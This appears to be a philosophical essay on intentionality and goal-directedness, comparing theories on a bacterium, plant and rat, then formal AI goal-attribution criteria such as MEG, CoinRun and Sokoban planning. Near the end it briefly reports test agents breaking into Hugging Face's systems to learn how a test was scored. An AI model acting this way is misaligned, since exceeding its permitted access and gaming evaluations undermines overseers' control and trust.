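- A plant turns to the light. A growth hormone collects on the shaded side of the stem, where the cells then lengthen more than those on the lit side, and the stem bends.
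- In an outcome-devaluation test, a rat stops pressing a lever for a food that has since made it ill.

### Directedness in whatever sustains itself

The psychologist J. Scott Jordan has one of the most inclusive theories. In *The Intentional Nature of Self-Sustaining Systems*, he describes organisms as systems that sustain themselves and embody the contexts they live in. A fish's gills, for instance, suit water rather than air, so its body reflects something about its surroundings. Jordan concludes that such a system is by nature about its context and directed towards sustaining itself.

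The bacterium, the plant and the rat all sustain themselves, so they all meet the theory's criterion. The rat would still meet it if it kept pressing for the food that made it ill, because it would still be alive. The theory therefore gives us no way to distinguish an action done for its outcome from a habit.

It is also doubtful that gills are about water in the way that the belief that there is butter in the refrigerator is about butter. The belief can be false, but it isn't clear what it would mean for gills to be false. Gills fit water as a key fits a lock, but few people would say that a key is about its lock.

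Self-sustainment may also be too broad a criterion. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting and vaporising the wax that feeds it. The philosopher Evan Thompson, who also traces aboutness to the way organisms maintain themselves, excludes the flame because it doesn't produce its own parts, whereas a cell does, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

### How far ahead a system can be directed

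Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, requires anticipation as well as self-maintenance for intentionality. Suppose an organism has learned, either during its life or through the evolution of its species, that condition A regularly comes before condition B. If detecting A makes the organism prepare for B, its inner processes are about B. The organism must also give something up now for the sake of its stability later. The further ahead in time an organism can be directed, the further along the continuum it is. People who sow in spring so as not to go hungry in winter are near the far end.

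Some strains of wild yeast meet this criterion. They prefer glucose, but when it starts to fall, they begin the energy-intensive process of preparing to digest another sugar, galactose. They can start up to 3.8 hours before the glucose runs out. If the glucose supply recovers, the yeast has wasted that energy, so its inner state can be wrong in a way that gills can't.

Sims's continuum excludes responses that merely react to a present stimulus, which makes the bacterium and the plant hard to place. The bacterium responds to sugar that is already touching it, which looks like a reaction. But a rise in sugar is usually followed by more sugar, and the bacterium keeps swimming as if more were coming. The plant bends towards light that already falls on it, although the new growth will also catch light later. Bacteria and plants also provide clearer examples of anticipation. *E. coli* reduces its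 oxygen-based respiration before the oxygen runs low, and a common weed called purslane grows away from neighbours that will later compete with it for light. The rat clearly belongs on the continuum, since its behaviour depends on what pressing would bring.

Distance into the future is an odd measure of how advanced a system is, though, because the yeast looks ahead by hours and the rat only by seconds, which would rank the yeast above the rat. Sims treats the scale as a first approximation and leaves aside other measures, such as whether a system can combine its representations. He also notes that organisms at the upper end of the continuum can represent a future state without acting on it, whereas in simple organisms anticipation and behaviour always occur together. That difference seems a better reason to rank a planning animal above yeast.

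Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, propose a related measure, the "temporal thickness" of a system's generative model. A generative model assigns probabilities to what the system will sense, given the hidden state of the world, and it is thicker if it covers more of the past and future. The proposal relies on the free energy principle, on which we can describe self-organising systems as keeping down the quantity

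*F* = −log *P*(*o* | *m*) + KL[*Q*(*s*) ‖ *P*(*s* | *o*, *m*)].

Here *o* is what the system senses, *m* is its model, and *s* is the hidden state of the world. The first term measures surprise. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.7 if the model gave the observation a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The second term measures how far the system's estimate of the hidden state, *Q*(*s*), is from the estimate that the model and the observation together justify. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. An animal that feels warmer than it expected can reduce *F* by concluding that the day is hot, or by moving into the shade.

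Reducing *F* from moment to moment isn't enough for agency, since a cooling cup of tea can be described as doing that too. Beni and Friston reserve advanced agency for systems whose models include the future results of their own possible actions. Such a system can also reduce its *expected* free energy, which is how bad it expects an action's results to be, minus the information it expects to gain. A woman who thinks her tea might be too hot can add milk to avoid scalding her tongue, or take a small sip to find out.

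This measure therefore has a break between systems that model the results of their actions and systems that don't. Beni and Friston say that a single cell may lack advanced agency, in which case the bacterium is goal-directed only in the basic sense that also applies to the tea. The same is presumably true of the plant, because bending doesn't seem to require comparing one action with another. The rat does model the results of its actions, since what it expects from pressing affects whether it presses.

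Beni and Friston give examples of thickness but don't calculate it for any organism. They also write that systems with thick models "look as if" they evaluate the results of different choices. If this is only a way of describing the rat, the break may be between two kinds of useful description, as Dennett would expect, rather than between two kinds of system.

### Consciousness or representation as a threshold

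Brizio and Tirassa (2016), in *Biological Agency*, divide species into groups instead of placing them on a scale. They capitalize "Intentional" to show that they mean aboutness, not purpose. In non-Intentional species, sensory signals trigger movements. Members of Intentional species experience the world and give it meaning. Some of these species are also meta-Intentional, which means that their members experience themselves as part of the world. Brizio and Tirassa confidently place only humans in this subgroup. They think aboutness requires consciousness, because things can have meaning only from a point of view, and only a conscious being has one.

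Their example of a non-Intentional system is a winged insect. It prepares to land when the pattern of light below it expands, and to take off when a pattern above it expands. It reacts the same way to a falling rose petal and a newspaper swung at it. A gazelle, in contrast, may see a river as a place to drink, but when a lion is chasing it, it sees the same river as something that might stop the lion.

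Brizio and Tirassa are confident that vertebrates are conscious. They are less sure about invertebrates, but treat them as non-Intentional because nothing in their behaviour suggests what they might be conscious of. By this reasoning, the bacterium and the plant are below the threshold and the rat is above it. The rat would be above it even if it kept pressing the lever, because it would still be a vertebrate. But the idea of meaning does fit the rat's behaviour, since the lever, like the river, has come to mean something different.

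The argument about insects may exclude some vertebrates as well. A frog will snap at a small dark pellet that moves past it like a fly. If an insect's failure to tell a petal from a newspaper suggests that it isn't conscious of either, the frog's mistake should suggest the same about the frog. Brizio and Tirassa could reply that the rest of a frog's behaviour is more flexible, but their argument would then depend largely on flexibility, which we can observe without first deciding whether frogs are conscious.

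Brinck and Gärdenfors, in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, use representation as the threshold for intention. In their view, an animal represents something when it adds information to what its senses provide. A chicken that sees a shape in the sky *as a hawk* does this, and so can be mistaken, whereas an animal that moves towards light because the light directly triggers its movements does not. Beyond this threshold they distinguish three levels.

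1. At the lowest level, the subject has representations, even if something in the present situation has to prompt them. A cat waiting at a mouse-hole represents the mouse although it can't see it, because the mouse has just run in.
2. At the intermediate level, the subject has an "inner world" of detached representations, which can stand for things that are not present. It can use them to try out actions in its head. It must also represent where it is itself, since a map of a maze is of no use to a rat that can't locate itself on it.
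3. At the highest level, the subject can think about itself apart from its present situation. For example, someone may believe that she will lose her job and consider what she would do.

Brinck and Gärdenfors credit rats with detached representations because the psychologist Edward Tolman found that they could work out the best paths through mazes. The rat at the lever probably reaches the intermediate level too, since the lever may remind it of food that isn't present. Reaching that level doesn't require the rat to foresee its future wants, and Brinck and Gärdenfors doubt that a rat could set off for food now in anticipation of being hungry in two hours. If swimming up a gradient and bending towards light are like the simple movement towards light that Brinck and Gärdenfors describe, the bacterium and the plant represent nothing and are below the threshold.

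But bacteria may sometimes add information. *E. coli* combines a signal of the current sugar level with a trace of the recent past. Some bacteria also seem to make mistakes. In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske discussed marine bacteria with tiny internal magnets that guide them away from the oxygen-rich water near the surface. A bacterium moved from the southern hemisphere to the northern follows its magnet towards that water and dies. Dretske thought this was a plausible case of misrepresentation. Brinck and Gärdenfors could answer that the magnet simply turns the bacterium, which doesn't take the magnetic field for anything else. But they would then need to say more about what adding information involves.

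### Layers of directedness

In 2018 the philosopher Tobias Schlicht proposed separating directedness from representation. In his account, whole organisms are directed at things, while representation belongs to mental states and the mechanisms behind them. An organism is directed in the basic sense if it produces and maintains itself and needs things from its surroundings to do so. Because the bacterium needs sugar, sugar is *food* for it, and it can be directed at sugar without representing it. Dretske's bacterium is likewise directed at oxygen-free water, whether its magnet represents that water, north, or nothing.

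A creature needs representation when it is directed at something that can't guide it because it isn't there. Schlicht's main examples are things that don't exist, such as centaurs, but the same reasoning seems to apply to food that is merely absent. If someone removes the lump of sugar that produced the gradient, the bacterium may keep swimming towards where the lump was, but sugar still in the water guides it there. The plant also responds to light that reaches it. But no food reaches the rat during its test, so something in the rat has to stand for the food.

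Basic directedness differs from goal-directedness because it excludes some of the awkward cases. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without needing the room to be warm, and a marble doesn't need to reach the bottom of its bowl. Schlicht leaves open whether basic directedness is a form of cognition. He suggests that cognition may require a central system that combines information from different sources, which bacteria and plants may lack.

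Barandiaran and Rama also begin with self-maintenance, but they add a second layer of norms. The first layer is biological. A heart that pumps too slowly is doing badly because the rest of the body depends on it. The second layer consists of sensorimotor norms, which arise in a similar way from habits. Acting on a habit strengthens it. A habit on its own is more like a parasite than a subject, but an animal has many habits that depend on one another, and each can help or harm the rest. A goal is a temporary constraint on this network. While a rat is seeking food, for example, that goal affects where it walks, what it sniffs and whether it presses a lever.

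In this account, goal-directed behaviour depends on a nervous system and on muscles that let an animal move one way and then back again. Bacteria and plants therefore have biological norms but no sensorimotor goals. Rats have both, and they meet the requirement that a goal-directed system can give up coherently, because they stop pressing a lever for spoiled food. After very long training, rats sometimes keep pressing for food they no longer want, which would be a failure of coordination between one habit and the rest of the network. Barandiaran and Rama give a similar explanation for why an infant searches for a toy in its old hiding place after seeing it moved. They think the infant has a goal, but that her goals and movements are badly coordinated.

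The Venus flytrap is a harder case for Barandiaran and Rama. It closes when an insect touches its trigger hairs, and opens again if it has caught nothing. It has no nerves or muscles, yet it starts an action, reverses it, and ends it depending on the result. They could still exclude it because it has only this one routine and no network of habits. That would be a better reason than its lack of nerves, which concerns what the plant is made of rather than how its behaviour is organised.

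### The three cases compared

The table applies each criterion to the three cases. A few entries are the theorists' own verdicts, such as Brinck and Gärdenfors's view of rats, but most are inferences from the criteria.

| Theory | Criterion | Bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient | Plant turning to light | Rat that stops pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | The system has a goal | Has an intention | Has an intention | Has an intention |
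| Jordan | The system sustains itself | Directed and about its context | Directed and about its context | The same, whether or not it stops |
| Sims | It prepares at some cost for what it hasn't yet met | Doubtful | Doubtful | Passes |
| Beni and Friston | Its model includes the results of its own possible actions | Only basic goal-directedness | Only basic goal-directedness | Passes |
| Brizio and Tirassa | It consciously experiences the world | Non-Intentional | Non-Intentional | Intentional, whether or not it stops |
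| Brinck and Gärdenfors | It adds information to what it senses | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Probably the intermediate level |
| Schlicht | It needs things from its surroundings; representation is required for what is absent | Directed without representation | Directed without representation | Directed by means of representation |
| Barandiaran and Rama | It starts, adjusts and ends actions in relation to a goal, within a network of habits | Biological norms only | Biological norms only | Passes |

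The theories all attribute intentions to the rat but disagree about cells and plants. Jordan and Schlicht come closest to Lewis, since they find some directedness in every organism. But they don't show that a bacterium is set on getting sugar, or that it has settled on doing one thing rather than another. They support Lewis's belief that human purposes have very simple forerunners, but someone can accept this and still deny that the forerunners are intentions.

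Lewis's own examples, a T-cell and a leaf, are also less suitable than the bacterium and the plant because they are parts of larger organisms. A leaf doesn't sustain itself, so on Jordan's or Schlicht's criterion the plant is directed at the light and the leaf only helps the plant reach it. A T-cell does maintain itself, but when it pursues a foreign protein it is protecting the body, not feeding itself. If needs make a system directed, the need here seems to be the body's.

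## Attributing goals to artificial agents

A thermostat doesn't need the room to be warm, and a chess program doesn't need to win, so neither has a goal of its own under theories that trace goals to an organism's needs. People who build and study machines still attribute goals to them. Machines are easier to experiment on than infants, because a researcher can copy one, change a single part, run both copies and look inside them.

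If all goal-directed systems have intentions, a thermostat has one, and the only question is which of Lewis's levels it belongs to. Its switching depends on an outside event, which suggests Level II, but it forms no associations, so it may belong at Level I. A chess program that compares moves before choosing one looks more like Level IV. But if the desire Lewis requires is more than a tendency towards an end, neither machine has an intention.

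On a mixed model, we have to explain what a machine gains when it acquires intentions, and when this happens. These questions hardly arise for a thermostat, which doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but they do for a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Reinforcement learning trains the network by letting it act, giving it a reward that depends on the result, and adjusting the weights to make better-rewarded actions more likely. We can treat this training as the network's development and ask what it can do at the end that it couldn't do at the start.

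A mechanist would say that a network's weights explain its behaviour at every stage. Dennett would ask when it becomes useful to predict that behaviour by attributing goals to the network, and several AI researchers have turned his idea into formal criteria.

### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each thing the system might observe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

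They illustrate the criterion with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

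If the mouse goes left, its chance of success is 0.3, so it does better to go right. An experimenter can identify the mouse's goal in four steps.

1. Change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. Setting off to the left now gives the 0.7 chance, and a mouse that is after the cheese will switch to the left.
2. Restore the ice and put the cheese mostly on the left. The mouse should again switch.
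3. Hand out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and then change the ice. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
4. Make the mouse's choice have no effect on where it ends up, and then move the cheese. If the mouse still changes its choice, it isn't choosing for the sake of the consequences.

The third step resembles Piaget's test with the toy beside the rug, where pulling was no longer a means to the toy.

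The mouse must have a chance to learn about each change. If someone secretly moves the cheese and the mouse goes to the old place once, it has only made a mistake. Kenton and colleagues therefore have in mind changes that last for many trials.

### A heater that cools

Kenton and colleagues apply this criterion to a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. Suppose an engineer replaces the heater with a cooling unit on the same switch. At 18 degrees the thermostat turns the unit on, the room cools to 17, and the thermostat leaves the unit on. It will keep cooling the room until someone intervenes, so it isn't an agent by this criterion. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with* the process that created it as an agent.

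The thermostat fails the adaptation criterion even though it copes well with an open window, because the window changes the temperature of the room but not what the switch does. The criterion is therefore stricter than persistence and plasticity.

Suppose we train a small neural network to do the thermostat's job. Its input is the temperature, its output is "on" or "off", and its reward is higher the closer the room is to 20 degrees. After training, it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. We then fix the weights, as people often do before using a network, and replace the heater with the cooling unit. At 18 degrees the network turns the unit on and makes the room colder, failing as the thermostat did and for the same reason.

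If we leave the training procedure running, the network makes the same mistake at first. But in a cold room, it gets less reward for turning the unit on than for leaving it off. As long as the network sometimes tries both, training makes "off" more likely in a cold room and "on" more likely in a warm one, until the network has the opposite rule. The network and its training procedure together count as an agent.

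This result is odd if we think of training as development. The combined system was an agent on the first day of training, when the network was switching at random, because it would have learned a different rule from a different unit. It stopped being an agent when we fixed the weights, just after the network had become good at its task. This is the reverse of what a mixed model describes. The criterion identifies systems that can still learn from the consequences of what they do. That ability matters for agency, but it tells us little about whether a network has acquired a goal by learning.

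An infant's learning doesn't stop in this way, and it happens inside her. When DeCasper and Fifer's newborns changed their sucking after the rule changed, the change could be credited to the newborns rather than to a separate process that was training them. Lewis's leaf is more like the thermostat. If turning to the light began to harm the plant, its leaves would presumably keep turning, though natural selection might change the species over many generations. Kenton and colleagues remark that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That seems right about the leaf, but it means that the leaf's goal belongs partly to a process that took place before the leaf existed.

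The criterion also doesn't require a system to represent causes, since the babybot would presumably pass if someone tied the mobile to its other leg.

A network with fixed weights can sometimes adapt too. Suppose a network can remember the last few minutes, and we train it in many rooms, some with heaters and some with cooling units, without indicating which is which. The best rule it could learn is to try the switch, see what happens to the temperature, and act accordingly. A network that learned this rule would cope with the swap even with its weights fixed. Kenton and colleagues say only that trained policies *in general* aren't agents, so this network might be an exception.

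### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticize the adaptation criterion for giving only a yes or a no, and point out that the result can depend on how the researcher labels the variables. The researcher has to mark some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms", and the same situation can count as containing an agent with these labels but not without them. They propose a measure based on Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict it.

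Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares predictions from a goal with random guessing. In slightly simplified notation,

MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *s* is what the system observes, *d* is the action it then takes, and *n* is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. Each *m* is a model of an agent that pursues the goal in question with some degree of success and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. We use the model that best predicts the system, so a system can be goal-directed without being good at reaching its goal.

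For a single decision, the model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(*βu*), where *u* is how much the action is expected to achieve. If *β* is 0, all actions are equally likely, and the larger *β* is, the more likely the best action becomes.

MacDermott and colleagues work this out for a mouse that can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese counts as +1 and missing it as −1. If *β* is log 2, going towards the cheese has a weight of 2 and going away has a weight of 0.5, so the model predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 2/2.5, or 0.8. This matches the mouse, and the average log probability of what the mouse does is

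0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing gives log 0.5, or about −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0.

If we treat each reading as a choice between "on" and "off", and the goal as bringing the room closer to 20 degrees, the thermostat always makes the better choice and gets the highest score it can on this measure, 0.69. The trained network also scores 0.69, but its score rises gradually during training. The score starts near 0 if the network switches at random, and is 0.19 when it chooses correctly 80% of the time. MEG therefore describes training much as a mixed model with a vague boundary would, and freezing the weights doesn't change the score.

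With the cooling unit, the thermostat makes the worse choice every time but still scores 0.69, because a goal predicts behaviour equally well if the system always acts against it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such systems a negative score instead. The thermostat would then score −0.69, although nothing inside it has changed.

They tested the measure in a small simulated world, a grid with a goal square, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, MEG for the rewards that the researchers had set fell from 2.4 to 0.008. When they searched for whichever goal best fitted the behaviour, it fell from 26.1 to 0.09. (These scores can exceed 0.69 because they add up many decisions.)

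In another test, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured agents that acted optimally. MEG for the full goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at it. For the best-fitting goal, MEG stayed between about 32 and 35. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so they appeared to pursue a narrower goal than the one they had been given. This illustrates the old difficulty of deciding which of several outcomes is an agent's goal.

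The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. If we let the goal be the system's own actions, any system that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score, since we can always say that it wanted to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. If a system pursues a goal we didn't think to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. The researchers describe MEG as a measure of the *evidence* for goal-directedness, which seems right.

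### Which outcome explains the choice

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond these measures by defining what it means to do one thing *with the intention of* bringing about another. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, but she would no longer want to if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow.

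This separates aims from side effects. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him and the garage 4. Burning it gains him 6, and doing nothing gains him 0. If he were guaranteed the payment without a fire, doing nothing would gain him 10, which is at least as good as 6, so he intended to get the payment. If only the destruction of the car were guaranteed, doing nothing would still gain him 0, and he would still light the fire. So he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

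Ward and colleagues need a further condition, because guaranteeing both the payment and the destruction of the car would also remove Bob's reason for the fire. They count only the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason if guaranteed, which excludes the car. The smallest set can contain several outcomes. Someone who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax intends all three if guaranteeing only one or two of them would not remove her reason to give.

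The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already there. If someone might switch it off before it has the coffee, it may intend to prevent that too.

Since this definition depends on what an agent believes and values, Ward and colleagues add a version based only on behaviour, which tests whether the system changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always does what best serves its goals, however we change its surroundings, and that changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly, at best.

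We could try the test on Lewis's two-month-old by continuing to show her the picture and play the song whether or not she pulls the string. If she was pulling to make them happen, she should pull less. A habit would probably weaken too, because pulling would no longer make any difference, so only a quick drop would do much to help us distinguish the two.

Whether the thermostat intends to warm the room depends on how strictly we apply the test. If a neighbour's pipes keep the room at 20 degrees, the thermostat leaves the heater off. Its output is different, but it is still following the rule "on below 20, off above". Ward and colleagues' definition compares policies, and the thermostat's policy hasn't changed, so strictly speaking it doesn't intend the room to be warm. When they test language models, however, they count any answer with a different meaning as a change of policy, even though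 a language model with fixed weights is also applying one rule to different inputs. By this looser standard, the thermostat does intend to warm the room.

They acknowledge that, under their behavioural definition, a very broad range of systems could have intentions. They think the definition is more appropriate the better we can describe a system as a rational agent, so attributing intentions is again a matter of degree.

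### Whether the answer depends on a frame of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can't avoid choices like the one between counting changes of rule and counting changes of output. It takes four conditions for agency, mainly from earlier work by Barandiaran and others, and argues that each depends on a choice we have to make first.

- **A boundary.** A person using a stick may or may not include the stick. In the heater example, the boundary may or may not include the training procedure.
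- **Being the source of one's actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. Whether a model of a situation represents something as the source of an action depends on which causes we put into the model, as Kenton and colleagues also say.
- **A goal.** We can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. We can also explain any behaviour whatsoever by saying that the system values every outcome equally, so we need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
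- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if we count every change of output, but not if we count only changes of the rule.

Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on a "reference frame", meaning a choice on each of these points. Lewis's leaf adapts when it turns if the frame counts every change of output as adaptation, but not if it counts only changes to the rule.

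Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A passenger walking down a train moves at one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, but we usually know which speed we need. Similarly, if we want to know how a network with fixed weights will handle a cooling unit, we should leave the training procedure outside the system's boundary. We should include it if we want to know what more training would do. Abel and colleagues show that more than one frame is available, but that doesn't make all frames equally good. They leave open how to choose among frames, though they suggest that one might prefer the frame that best predicts or explains the system. They also leave a formal proof of their claim and an exact definition of a frame for later work.

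### Goals and plans that appear in training

Even when we know exactly what a training procedure rewards, we may not know what goal the network has acquired. Ward and colleagues discuss an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is ordinarily always at the right end. Networks trained on the ordinary game learned to play well, but when researchers put the coin somewhere else, they ran past it to the end of the level. Other networks, trained on levels where the coin appeared in many places, went to the coin wherever it was.

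In their behavioural test, Ward and colleagues consider what a network does when the coin is right in front of it, so that getting it is guaranteed. The network trained on the ordinary game still runs to the end, so getting the coin wasn't by itself its reason for going there. The network with more varied training no longer heads for the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. The test is incomplete, because in principle they would have to check every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which isn't feasible. But it shows why a trainer can't identify a network's goal from its success in training. In the ordinary game, a network that runs to the end always gets the coin, so it succeeds whichever of the two is its goal.

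Training can also produce planning in a network that nobody designed to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The version used in the study has four boxes on an eight-by-eight grid. Planning ahead helps because the player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate model of the game in which to try out moves.

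Other researchers had already found that networks of this type play better when they have extra time to compute before moving. Planning would explain this, but so might complicated rules of thumb, so Bush and colleagues looked inside the network. They say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence, and they looked for evidence of each.

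They looked for the plans using *probes*, simple programs that predict a piece of information from the activity inside a network. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square, and from which side. The probes did far better than similar programs that were given only the board. Each probe had just 160 adjustable numbers and used only the activity at its own square. A program that small could not easily compute the solution itself, so the information was probably already in the network.

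Drawn together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These plans changed as the network computed. In one case, it began with a short route for a box, which turned out to be impossible, and replaced it with a longer one. It extended paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and worked on several parts of the plan at once. Finally, the researchers steered what the network did by changing the activity that represented a plan. This is the most important step, because a probe might also detect information that the network never uses.

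Bush and colleagues report that the network's plans emerged during training, together with their outward sign, the ability to benefit from extra time to compute. This supports the mixed model against Lewis's argument from creation, because a system without plans acquired them through many small adjustments to its weights, and researchers can trace at least part of the process. It is only an analogy for infants, since a newborn's brain is very different from a network with random weights.

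It's less clear that the network gained *intentions*. Tomasello and colleagues define an intention as a plan that an organism chooses in pursuit of a goal, and the network meets most of this definition. It also represents pushes that it hasn't yet made. But it has no desire in Lewis's sense, unless a tendency to solve puzzles is enough. And if we fixed its weights and changed the game so that boxes moved the opposite way when pushed, it would probably keep making plans for the old game, and so fail the adaptation criterion despite having plans.

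### Language models

Language models are harder to classify, because a new prompt can change their behavior without further training. Ward and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 this way. They told it that a user thought he was having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told him to get emergency help and not to treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4's first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

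In another test, GPT-4 was given the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana straight away, but continued if the user mentioned an apple.

One of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. The aspirin example has the same problem, because an ambulance on its way also changes what advice is sensible.

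Failure is as hard to interpret as success. A model may fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it lacks the ability, just as a six-month-old may want a toy on a cloth and not know how to get it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate these explanations by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has. For example, if a model measures blocks accurately when that is its whole task, but guesses their heights when it has to build the tallest possible tower, the problem is how it pursued the goal, since it could have measured them. They tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that required several abilities, and found that most weren't fully goal-directed in this sense. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones.

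*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes like those used on the Sokoban network. The researchers first checked what their agent could do, then altered its surroundings and gave it tasks where it had to reach one goal in order to reach another. The agent handled these intermediate goals, as well as changes that left a task equally difficult. Harder tasks affected its performance, and so did irrelevant things that looked like goals. A perfectly goal-directed agent would ignore such distractions, but people often fail to ignore them too.

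The researchers also used probes to test whether the model's internal activity contained information about the goal before and after the model reasoned. Probes could help when behaviour fits several goals, but the CoinRun and Sokoban cases suggest some caution. A network may contain information about an outcome without acting to bring it about, so researchers also need to change that information and see whether the behaviour changes.

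People also attribute goals to AI systems outside such experiments. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test was scored.

To attribute a goal to an artificial agent is, at minimum, to claim that we can explain and predict what it does by an outcome it pursues. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, we can also test the attribution. If agents break into a system to learn how a test is scored, similar agents that already have this information should break in less often. If they break in just as often, the attributed motive is probably wrong or incomplete.

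The statement doesn't imply that the agents are conscious, or that they feel anything like the desire that Lewis considers part of every goal. It also doesn't imply that they settled on a plan in advance, since an action can have an aim without a prior intention. These further claims require other evidence, such as plans that researchers can find inside the system and alter. An attribution based on behaviour in one setting also doesn't establish what the system will do in another, as the CoinRun network showed when someone moved the coin.
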